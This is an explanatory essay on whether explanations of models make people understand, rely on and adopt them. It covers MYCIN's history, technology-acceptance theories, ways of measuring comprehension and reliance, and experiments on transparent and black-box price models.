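# Do explanations that help people understand a model make them use it more?

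## The expectation that people will use a model once they understand it

Many organisations give their staff a model, a computer program that uses data about past cases to make a prediction or recommendation about a new one, and let the staff decide whether to follow it. For example, a stock planner at a fashion company might intend to send eight handbags to a shop when the model recommends fourteen. The planner can send eight, fourteen or a number in between. If the company adds an explanation, which is information about how the model works or why it gave a particular output, it seems natural to expect that the planner will be more willing to send fourteen. Much of the work on explanation tools, the software that produces this information, rests on that expectation. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) tested a version of it with employees of a fashion company in *Why Providing Humans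 with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*.

"Use" can mean reliance or adoption. Reliance is how far a person's decision on a given case follows the model's recommendation. Adoption is making the model part of one's work, both initially and in the long term. A planner who opens the tool every Monday but always overrides its recommendations has adopted it without relying on it. "Understanding" can likewise mean comprehension or felt understanding. Comprehension can be tested, for instance by asking the planner to predict what the model will recommend for the next shop. Felt understanding is the planner's own rating of how well they grasp the model, and it can be high when comprehension is low.

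### Two ways to explain a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes two common approaches. One is to build a transparent model, which is simple enough for the user to see all of its inner workings. Suppose the planner's model is a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the shop sold 10, 12 and 17 bags. The forecast is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 17 = 14.1, or about 14 bags. The planner can check this on paper and see what the calculation leaves out, such as next week's public holiday.

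The other approach starts with a black-box model, one too complex to follow by hand, and explains individual outputs after the fact. One popular method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Roughly, a separate program makes small changes to the inputs, such as lowering last week's sales or removing the holiday, and records the model's recommendation each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those recommendations, giving the most weight to those for inputs closest to the real case. The planner sees how much each input contributed, for example that last week's sales raised the recommended number by four and the holiday raised it by two.

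That weighted sum is a surrogate for the model, so a planner who understands it does not necessarily understand the model. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) therefore distinguishes explanations that come from the model making the decisions from those that come from a surrogate, and global explanations (about the whole model) from local ones (about one output). A local explanation for one shop may not help much with the next. Neither kind necessarily answers the question the planner probably has, which is why the output was fourteen rather than eight. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025), reviewing earlier work, lists answering this kind of contrastive question among the features of an effective explanation.

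### Where the expectation came from

The idea took shape in medicine in the 1970s, around expert systems, which were programs that reasoned with if-then rules taken from specialists. The best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that gave advice on infections and antibiotics. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's book about the project, a command called RULE printed the LISP code for the rule the program was currently trying. At their weekly meetings, the team noticed that the same rule in English would give a physician a partial justification. Then in 1973 Gorry, whose group at M.I.T. had built a program that made good decisions about acute kidney failure, argued that experts could use and improve such a program directly only if it gave reasons a physician could follow. The link between explanation and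 acceptance "seemed immediately intuitive" to the MYCIN team.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) open *Methods for Generating Explanations* by asserting that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. They offer no evidence for this, and hardly any existed at the time. In their worked example, the medical program MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN answers that this will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) and prints the rule it is using. The rule is that if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's certainty scale) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. If the physician types WHY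 again, MYCIN explains that the larger goal is to identify the organism. The physician can also type HOW to see the grounds for any fact on the list.

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, says the builders were convinced that physicians had rejected purely statistical programs largely because they lacked explanations, but could not prove it without a controlled study in a clinic. They ran a survey instead. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) questioned 146 physicians, 85 of whom had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford. The physicians rated fifteen possible demands on a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions scored highest, at 1.42, ahead of being portable and available at any time, at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45.

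*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* treats this result as confirmation of the early intuition. The result does confirm that physicians wanted explanations. But the questionnaire dealt with applications "real or imagined" and did not measure anyone's use of them, so it does not show whether physicians who got an explanation would have followed the advice.

The same study also compared physicians' answers before and after a tutorial, which bears a little more closely on that question. Their self-reported knowledge of computing concepts rose from a mean of 15.0 concepts to 25.5. The number of computing applications they found acceptable, out of eight, went from 5.8 to 6.0, which was not a significant change. This is weak evidence because only half of the participants returned the second questionnaire, acceptance was already high (as Teach and Shortliffe point out), and the tutorial taught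 computing in general rather than the reasoning of one program. The physicians' demands of such systems did go up after the tutorial, from an average of 0.44 to 0.72.

MYCIN could explain its advice, but no hospital ever used it routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives reasons that have little to do with understanding. Most physicians seemed content with the way they already chose antibiotics. A consultation would have meant finding a free terminal, logging on and typing in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, which could have taken half an hour or an hour. MYCIN's builders expected physicians to reject it and never ran the clinical trial, so nobody knows how physicians would have responded to the explanations on a ward. The builders were the strongest believers in explanation, but they did not think it would be enough. They designed their next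 program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy, to fit into a clinic's working day. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that the physician would otherwise have filled in by hand. ONCOCIN went into limited use in May 1981.

The belief in explanation continued after expert systems and carried over to machine-learning models, which are much harder to read than a list of rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that people resist algorithms more because it is hard to see how a complex model reached its decision, and that worries about unfair black-box models have kept some managers from deploying them. *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems* (2021) describes a chain in which explainability supports understanding, understanding leads to trust, and trust helps a system gain acceptance. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations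 for Appropriate Trust* (2022) calls explanations a "crucial and powerful" way to raise both understanding and trust.

Some papers question this expectation. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* argues that the literature's common assumption, "that we trust what we understand", may be incomplete, because people may also need trust precisely where explanation is difficult. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) raises a philosophical objection. Even when a user has received a clear explanation of an accurate black-box model and understands it as well as anyone could, trusting it still involves a decision to accept its output and act on it. That decision depends on the user's interests, goals, resources and appetite for risk. For example, a planner who is personally accountable for unsold handbags may fully understand why the model recommends sending fourteen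 and still send only eight.

### What theories of technology acceptance already include

Information systems researchers had studied for years why people adopt some software and not others, and understanding plays a surprisingly small part in their answers. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed the two main measures in the Technology Acceptance Model. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would be free of effort. In two studies with 152 users and four programs, usefulness correlated at 0.63 with current use and 0.85 with expected future use, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for ease of use. Ease of use seemed to matter largely because it made a program look more useful. Users reported their own current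 use and predicted their own future use, which may have inflated the correlations.

By 2003 the field had at least eight rival models with 32 proposed causes among them. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared the eight on data from four organisations over six months and merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. It keeps four causes:

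- performance expectancy, close to Davis's usefulness;
- effort expectancy, close to his ease of use;
- social influence, the degree to which a person perceives that people who matter to him or her think that he or she should use the system;
- facilitating conditions, the degree to which a person believes that the organisation and its technical set-up support use.

The theory explained about 70 percent of the variation in people's intention to use a system, compared with 17 to 53 percent for the eight older models. Actual use depends not only on intention but also directly on facilitating conditions. Social influence mattered where the organisation made use compulsory, and mainly in the early stages.

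The standard theory of why people adopt software includes the influence of colleagues, managers and working conditions, which an on-screen explanation does little to change. It doesn't include understanding a model's reasoning. The closest factor is effort expectancy, which is measured partly by asking whether a person's interaction with the system would be "clear and understandable". A planner could agree with that without knowing how the model arrived at fourteen. Effort expectancy also predicted intention to use software only just after training. If understanding worked only by making a model easier to use, one would expect it to help with first use and then fade.

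It would be unfair to make too much of this, because UTAUT grew out of research on office software that made no recommendations. Wolfe, Price and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to AI at a multinational consulting firm in *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI*. They argue that using AI systems often requires conceptual understanding, because users have to interpret uncertain outputs and judge how closely to supervise the systems. They also add attitude, anxiety and confidence in one's own ability to the theory's list of causes. On their account, a person may find an AI tool easy to operate and still feel unable to work with it.

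### The argument in five premises

The argument that explaining a model will get people to use it has five premises, and it fails if any of them is false. Its conclusion could still be true, because an explanation might increase use in some other way, for example by satisfying a manager who then tells the staff to use the model.

1. **People underuse models because they do not understand them.** This makes two claims, that people follow or adopt models less than they should and that poor understanding is the cause. It would be in trouble if staff who failed a test on the model followed it as readily as staff who passed, or if those who passed left the tool unopened because it cost them half an hour.

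2. **Explanations raise comprehension.** The evidence to look for is a randomised comparison in which people who see explanations predict the model's outputs no better than people who see none. A rise in felt understanding would not rescue the premise.

3. **Comprehension raises reliance.** An experiment would count against this if explanations improved people's test scores while their decisions moved no closer to the model's recommendations, or moved further away. A rise in both is weaker support than it looks. *Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023), on a program that infers what goal an agent is pursuing, took as its hypotheses that explanations improve understanding and that better understanding fosters trust, and compared people who saw explanations with people who saw none. That design can reveal whether explanations change both measures, but not whether one change caused the other, since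 an explanation may reassure someone who has learned nothing from it. The MYCIN team's version was more careful. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, people come to trust a system on new cases if they understand how it reached its conclusions on earlier ones and also believe that the process is reasonable. Without that second condition the premise is a good deal bolder.

4. **Reliance on single cases becomes adoption at work.** In an experiment the recommendation is already on the screen, whereas a planner at work has to open the tool, on a busy day, with other ways of getting the job done. People who followed a model closely in a trial and dropped it within months would count against the premise. So would a workplace where adoption tracked the manager's instructions and bore no relation to how far people had relied on the model before.

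5. **More use is better.** This fails if the extra recommendations that people follow are the ones the model gets wrong. The better aim would then be appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. There is also the matter of who benefits. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) observes that the explanations in these apps are there to win enough trust for people to follow the advice on where to seek care, and so to take some load off the health system. The person holding the phone wants to know what is causing the symptoms.

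## How understanding and use are measured

To test whether understanding a model makes people rely on it more, researchers have to measure both understanding and reliance, and they have several ways of measuring each. The choice matters because two measures taken from the same person can easily support opposite conclusions. Suppose the stock planner writes down, before she sees the recommendation, that the model will suggest fourteen handbags. It does, but she sends eight. An experimenter would call the explanation a success if they recorded only her guess, but a failure if they recorded only her order.

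### Testing comprehension

The most direct test is to give people the inputs for a new case and have them guess the model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues score each guess by its simulation error, which is the size of the difference between the model's output, m, and the person's guess, u, written |m − u|. If the planner had guessed eleven bags when the model recommended fourteen, her simulation error would have been three bags. When the outputs are categories, such as approving or refusing a loan, researchers measure the share of correct guesses instead.

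People can score well on this test without understanding the model. If a model is usually right, someone who knows the subject can predict its output by working out the right answer. An experienced doctor, for example, would predict an accurate diagnostic program's output fairly well without having used it before. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore balanced their cases by whether the model was right, so that working out the right answer would not help. Because people also learn about a model by watching it, the comparison group saw the same example cases without explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the same people predict a language model's behaviour before and after they see its own explanations. Apart from any effect of practice, the improvement measures what the explanations added.

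*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this kind of test forward simulation and distinguishes it from counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees a case with its output and explanation, then predicts the output after the researcher changes an input. In the earlier example, the model forecast sales from a three-week average with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If last week's sales had been 7 bags instead of 17, the forecast would have been 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 7 = 9.1, so a planner who understands the model should answer nine. The researcher can also ask how many bags the shop would have had to sell last week for the model to recommend twenty. The planner has to work backwards from the output to the input to find the answer, which is 29.

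Language models are harder to test this way because their inputs can be almost any text. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses simulation precision. People see a question with the model's answer and explanation, and judge what answer these imply for a slightly different question. Precision is the share of those judgments that match the model's actual answer, leaving out questions the explanation does not settle. People are told to stick to the explanation and use their own knowledge only to fill its gaps, because otherwise two people with different ideas of common sense would get different scores for the same explanation.

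A more demanding test is to have people predict the model's errors. To do this, a planner must know about both the world and the model, for example that a public holiday is coming and that a three-week average doesn't account for it. Researchers often infer this ability from behaviour instead. They include a case where the model is badly wrong and check whether people's own answers move away from its output. This is convenient, but it doesn't separate noticing an error from acting on it, since someone may spot the mistake and defer to the model anyway.

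Factual questions are the easiest to write and probably the weakest test of understanding. Before participants could continue, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made them answer a multiple-choice question about how many inputs the model used. This is a sensible check that people have read the instructions, but someone could pass it with no idea what the model would predict. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that multiple-choice tests in general can overstate understanding, because people guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. Asking people to explain the model in their own words avoids this, but someone then has to grade the answers.

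### Felt understanding and over-interpretation

Researchers measure felt understanding by asking people how much they agree with statements about themselves. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of an AI system that recommends settings for an egg-cooking machine, one statement was "I was able to understand how the egg cooking machine works". Average agreement was 3.12 without an explanation, close to neutral, and 3.70 with one. These ratings do not measure whether people could predict the system's next recommendation.

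*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of a system that makes recommendations to groups, measures tested and self-rated understanding separately. Participants answered six test questions and rated how well they understood the model before and after the test. The analysis uses the later ratings. The timing could matter, since struggling with the questions may well change how much people think they know.

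Even a good score on an ordinary comprehension test leaves open whether the person knows where the explanation stops. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 crowd workers in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants read about a model that predicts whether a person has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. For about half of them it was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and for the rest it was a decision tree, which works through a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Both are simple enough to explain exactly, so any misunderstanding could not come from an explanation that misdescribed the model. Each participant saw four explanations, each for a different disease and a different person:

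- feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relies on each input overall;
- a decision surface, a map of how one person's result would change if two inputs varied and the others stayed fixed;
- a counterfactual, a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse the result;
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the statements could be judged true or false from the explanation. For example, a decision surface for glucose and body mass index shows how the model's prediction changes with those two inputs. The statement that they are the most influential of the seven inputs cannot be inferred from it, because the other five are held constant.

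When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement true or false, 85 percent of answers were right for the decision surface, 68 percent for feature importance, 53 percent for the counterfactual and 50 percent for the model itself. Guessing at random between "true" and "false" would also score 50 percent. When the explanation did not give enough information, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39 percent of those answers were right. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

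Xuan and colleagues conclude that people over-interpret most the explanations they understand most easily. The results for the decision surface and the feature-importance chart fit this conclusion when compared with those for the counterfactual, but the results for the bare model fit it less well. People found the bare model the hardest of the four explanations to understand, yet they were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two easy ones. The pattern also does not extend to individuals, since participants who scored well on the settled statements did not do significantly better or worse on the open ones. A more cautious reading is that how well people understand what an explanation shows does not reliably predict whether they recognise what it leaves out.

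Participants rated the decision surface the easiest to understand, followed by feature importance, the counterfactual and the bare model, the same order as their scores on the settled statements. A designer who relied on those ratings would have picked the decision surface without learning that people were reading too much into it. Participants' confidence would not have revealed the problem either. For feature importance and the bare model, people who drew an unfounded conclusion were more confident than those who saw that they could not draw a conclusion.

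Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, ran a similar test with 316 people and a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. People who saw only a feature-importance chart for each applicant were right on 67.6 percent of the questions that the chart could answer and 28.7 percent of those it could not. Another group first practised with a chatbot, which told them when a question went beyond the chart and then offered an explanation that did answer it. When they took the test without the chatbot, they recognised 65.7 percent of the unanswerable questions. Although they did much better on these questions, their ratings of how easy the chart was to understand were not significantly higher than the first group's.

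### Stated trust and stated willingness

The weakest measure of use is stated trust, which researchers usually collect by asking people to rate statements about the system. It is easy to collect and very common in some fields. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in human-like agents, counts 46 studies that measured trust only by self-report and seven that used people's decisions or behaviour.

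In *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on a three-item trust scale shifted when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and they predicted people's intention to rely on it. But people may not act as they intend. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, apparently because they found a chatbot easier to approach than a person. This evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it shows that trust and reliance can differ but not how often they do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in because they have no choice.

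Stated willingness to use a model is a little stronger as a measure because it concerns a definite action. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for example, participants rated how likely they were to return to the model with similar questions. Davis's measure of expected future use, which correlated strongly with usefulness, was similar. But people can say they would use a model without having to find the time, learn the tool or give up a method they already like. They may also say yes out of politeness if they think the researcher built it.

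### Agreement, deviation and weight of advice

Measures of reliance use people's decisions instead of their opinions. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer.

Agreement alone cannot distinguish a person who follows the model from one who would have reached the same answers without it. Suppose the planner decides whether to restock a bag at ten shops, and her final decision matches the model's for eight of them. Her agreement fraction is 0.8. If her initial decision already matched the model's for six shops, she disagreed with it on only four. She switched to the model's answer for two of those four, so her switch fraction is 0.5.

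Some studies don't record people's answers before they see the AI's recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance in such cases by using a control group that never sees the recommendation. If 60 percent of the control group disagree with the recommendation but only 45 percent of those who see it do, disagreement has fallen by 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 0.25. This rate is for the group as a whole and cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

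Agreement and switching are both all-or-nothing measures. A planner who raises her order from eight to twelve when the model recommends fourteen has evidently taken some account of it, but she counts as neither agreeing nor switching. Numerical decisions need a measure of distance, and the simplest is deviation, |m − u₂|, where u₂ is the person's final estimate or decision. Deviation is easy to confuse with simulation error, which instead compares the model's prediction with the person's guess of what the model will predict. The planner who expected the model to recommend fourteen and sent eight had a simulation error of zero and a deviation of six.

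Deviation takes no account of where the person started. Weight of advice does. It is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the model's estimate that the person moves:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's estimate before seeing the model's. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the model's estimate, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they averaged the two estimates.

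Ana and Ben each estimate the price of a flat, see the model's estimate of $1,000,000, and then estimate again.

| | First estimate | Final estimate | Deviation | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $600,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | 0.5 |
| Ben | $900,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 | 0 |

Ben took no advice, but he looks more reliant than Ana when measured by deviation, because he finished closer to the model. His estimate happened to be near the model's from the start, whereas Ana changed hers by $200,000 and still finished further away. If the flat sells for $850,000, Ben and Ana are both wrong by $50,000. Neither measure shows whether it was wise to follow the model, since that depends on the true price, which only measures of appropriate reliance include.

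The same thing can happen to whole groups. If people who see an explanation start out closer to the model, they will deviate less from it even if nobody takes its advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar in a pilot for one of their apartment-price experiments. For each apartment in turn, participants gave a first estimate (u₁, which is supposed to be what a person thinks without the model), saw the model's estimate and revised their own. Those with the simplest transparent model gave first estimates closer to the model's, probably because they had learned its weights from earlier apartments. In the actual experiment, participants gave first estimates for all twelve apartments before they heard about any model.

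Weight of advice can't be calculated when a person's first estimate matches the model's. If Ben had started at $1,000,000, the formula would have divided by zero. Researchers leave such cases out, so an average weight of advice covers only cases where the person and the model disagreed at first. Small disagreements can produce extreme values. Someone who starts at $990,000 and drops to $970,000 gets a weight of 2. The formula above also ignores direction, so if Ana had reacted to the model by cutting her estimate to $400,000, she would still have scored 0.5. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) deals with the last two problems by keeping the sign of each difference, then counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

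Logg and colleagues report that people in earlier research usually moved only 30 to 35 percent of the way towards advice, although averaging their own estimate with another person's would generally have been more accurate. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. The average weight of advice was 0.30 when they were told the estimate came from other people and 0.45 when they were told it came from an algorithm. Participants learned almost nothing about how the algorithm worked, so a higher weight of advice does not show that people understand a model better.

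The measure also requires an estimate made before the person sees the advice. Experimenters can insist on one, and people decided first in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis review. At work, a planner may well look at the recommendation before forming her own view. Writing down a number first might also make her examine the case more carefully, which would change the behaviour being measured.

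### First use and retention

Adoption begins a step earlier, when a person first opens the tool. First use is the share of people who try the tool within a given period after it becomes available to them. If thirty of forty planners open it in the first month, first use is 75 percent. This figure includes planners who were only curious or whose manager told them to look, and it doesn't measure whether any of them followed a recommendation.

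Retention is the share of those first users who are still using the tool later. If twelve of the thirty planners still open it after six months, retention is 40 percent. This is the strongest of the measures because people have to keep spending time on the tool when they could do the job in other ways. It still depends on what the researcher counts as use, and when the tool is compulsory, it mostly shows that people obey instructions.

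A high score on a strong measure does not guarantee a high score on a weaker one. A planner who opens the tool every Monday and always overrides it counts fully towards retention, but her weight of advice is close to zero. Each measure has causes that hardly affect the others. Simulation error depends on how simple the model is, deviation on what people thought beforehand, first use on whether anybody mentioned the tool, and retention on how long the tool takes to use. An explanation might reduce simulation error by making the model's weights clear, without shortening a half-hour consultation. Researchers have to record two measures for the same people to find out whether one moves with the other.

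A laboratory task also cannot measure retention, however many people take part. Participants have agreed to finish the experiment, usually for pay, and they have no established routine that the model would disrupt. The session also ends long before any novelty could wear off; in the 2024 study by Xuan and colleagues, it took 13 minutes on average.

*Flattering to Deceive* (2024) comes about as close to measuring continued use as a single session can. Participants had to use a particular language model for the first part of a task and could then choose whether to keep using it for the later parts. Most experiments do not offer that choice, but participants made it within one sitting, with the model still open in front of them. Raees and Papangelis note that the research they review concentrates on one-off interactions and pays much less attention to how reliance changes over time. In 20 of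 their 22 studies the participants were novices, such as crowd workers, so they often had no job in which they could have kept using the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that they did not investigate adoption. They leave open the possibility that people are more willing to adopt a simple model because they find it more appealing, even if they follow its predictions no more closely than a complex model's.

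## Experiments in which people understood a model better but followed it no more

If understanding a model makes people rely on it more, people who get better at predicting its outputs should also make decisions closer to those outputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Their preregistered hypotheses were that people would find a simple, transparent model easier to predict, which they did, and that they would follow it more closely.

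### Pricing apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a linear regression that estimates the price of an apartment on the Upper West Side of New York by adding up weighted facts about it. They varied the number of inputs and whether participants could see the weights. Some participants saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others saw one with eight, which added the number of bedrooms, the total number of rooms, the days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and to a school. Half of each group saw the weights and half saw a black box. The researchers assigned participants to these four versions at random, and a fifth group had no model.

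Anyone who saw the weights of the two-input model could work out its predictions by hand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give a formula that adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the model predicts 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million.

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, whichever model they had. They also saw the same predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the main test, because the researchers had picked apartments for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Better predictions therefore could not explain any difference in how closely the groups followed the model on these apartments.

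Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments, where they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the true price. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The simulation error is how far their guess was from the model's prediction, and the deviation is how far their final estimate was from it. Experiment 3, with 1,000 new participants, measured weight of advice instead.

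| Version of the model | Simulation error (Experiment 1) | Deviation (Experiment 1) | Weight of advice (Experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, two inputs | $132,000 | $155,000 | 0.64 |
| Transparent, eight inputs | $261,000 | $164,000 | 0.64 |
| Black box, two inputs | $206,000 | $144,000 | 0.55 |
| Black box, eight inputs | $239,000 | $151,000 | 0.60 |

People who saw the transparent two-input model were much better at predicting its output than people who saw the other models were at predicting theirs. Yet their own estimates were $155,000 away from the model's, compared with $151,000 for people who saw the eight-input black box, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.5). Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 750 people and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants, but the result was the same. Participants' guesses of what the model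 would predict were off by an average of $12,000 for the transparent two-input model and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the others, while their own estimates were $14,000 away from the model's for both the transparent two-input model and the eight-input black box.

Showing people a model's internals did not guarantee that they understood it either. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, and they also followed it least. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this in an analysis they had not planned, so it is slightly weaker evidence than the main results, but it appeared in both experiments.

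Participants who had the model in Experiment 1 would have estimated prices more accurately by copying its predictions. They missed the true prices by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, depending on the version of the model, while those without it missed by $331,000.

In Experiment 1, people with the transparent two-input model were more confident that its predictions were right than people with the eight-input black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale (p < 0.001), but they did not follow it more. A designer who had asked only about confidence would have called the transparent version a success. The difference in confidence was small, though, and did not reappear in Experiment 2.

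In Experiment 3, participants made all their first estimates before they heard about any model. The weight of advice was 0.64 for the transparent two-input model and 0.60 for the eight-input black box, which again was not a significant difference (p = 0.2). It was 0.61 for another group, who saw the black box's predictions labeled "Human Expert", so whether the advice seemed to come from a person made little difference.

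Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had registered these comparisons between the transparent two-input model and the eight-input black box, but the comparisons change both transparency and the number of inputs. The results for transparency alone are mixed. In Experiment 3, people gave significantly more weight to the transparent models than to the black boxes (p = 0.001). In Experiment 1, people's predictions were about $12,000 further from those of the transparent models than from those of the black boxes (p = 0.02). Both results are in the statistical appendix, and the researchers give them little emphasis.

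One possible reason for the reversal is that participants in Experiment 1 had watched the model perform on ten apartments with known prices, so they could judge it by its record. Participants in Experiment 3 had no such record and may have judged the model by its formula instead. Nobody has tested this explanation on these data. Experiment 3 also didn't ask participants to guess the model's predictions, so it can't show whether those who gave the transparent models more weight were those who understood them.

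### Large errors that people failed to correct

The model overpriced the last two apartments in the main test. Its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overprices an apartment that has too many. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made up one such apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too much. The researchers suspected that people who could see the formula would be quicker to notice the error.

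In Experiment 1, people with a transparent model stayed closer to the model's inflated price for one unusual apartment than people with a black box did (p = 0.003), and the same happened in Experiment 2. The other unusual apartment was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the models overpriced by roughly 70 to 80 percent. People with a model priced it less accurately than people without one, and those with a transparent model were the least accurate.

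The difference disappeared in Experiment 3, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In Experiments 1 and 2, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who understood the model well had guessed that its prediction would be high, and seeing that number may have led them to raise their own estimate. In Experiment 3, people saw their own first estimate instead. The second reason is information overload. In the earlier experiments, a screen full of weights may have distracted people from the odd apartment itself, whereas in Experiment 3 they had already looked at every apartment before any weights appeared.

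Experiment 4 tested the overload account with 800 people. It used only the two-input model and dropped the step in which people guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Half of the participants saw a message with each unusual apartment, warning that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. The table gives people's average estimates for the three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet and for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

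| | Model's prediction | Transparent, no message | Black box, no message | Transparent, message | Black box, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | about $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | about $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

People with the transparent model again stayed closer to the inflated price than people with the black box when there was no message. With the message, the two groups did not differ significantly for either apartment. Anchoring on a guess of the model's prediction can't fully explain the gap, which appeared even when nobody made such a guess.

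Overload could explain the result, but so could other things. The message told people exactly what was wrong, so it would have helped anyone who had missed the problem, whatever the reason. For example, someone may see a line for bathrooms in the formula and assume that the calculation has already accounted for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not record what people looked at or ask them to think aloud, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about people's reasoning. The two-input formula also has only three numbers, which makes overload a less likely explanation.

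Whatever their cause, these results are discouraging for anyone who hopes transparency will improve decisions. People would have done better by following the model on ordinary apartments, but they did not follow it significantly more when it was simple and transparent. On unusual apartments, where they should have overruled the model, people who could see its weights followed it more in three of the four experiments.

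### Comprehension without trust

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, had 199 online workers study a linear model for admissions to a university master's programme. The model used fifteen facts about each applicant, such as test scores and grades, to sort applicants into four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Some participants saw a transparent version, with a bar chart of how the weighted facts added up to the decision. Others saw only the facts and the decision. Some could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others could only browse fixed examples. A control group got a plain list of the facts the model considered.

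The comprehension test had twelve questions. Some, for example, asked participants to predict the algorithm's decision for an applicant or pick the change that would most improve an applicant's chances. To keep people from scoring well on general knowledge alone, Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three of the facts and asked what would happen if, say, "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. Participants could earn a bonus of up to three dollars for correct answers.

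| Version | Comprehension (out of 12) | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Black box, fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Transparent, fixed examples | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Black box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Transparent, interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

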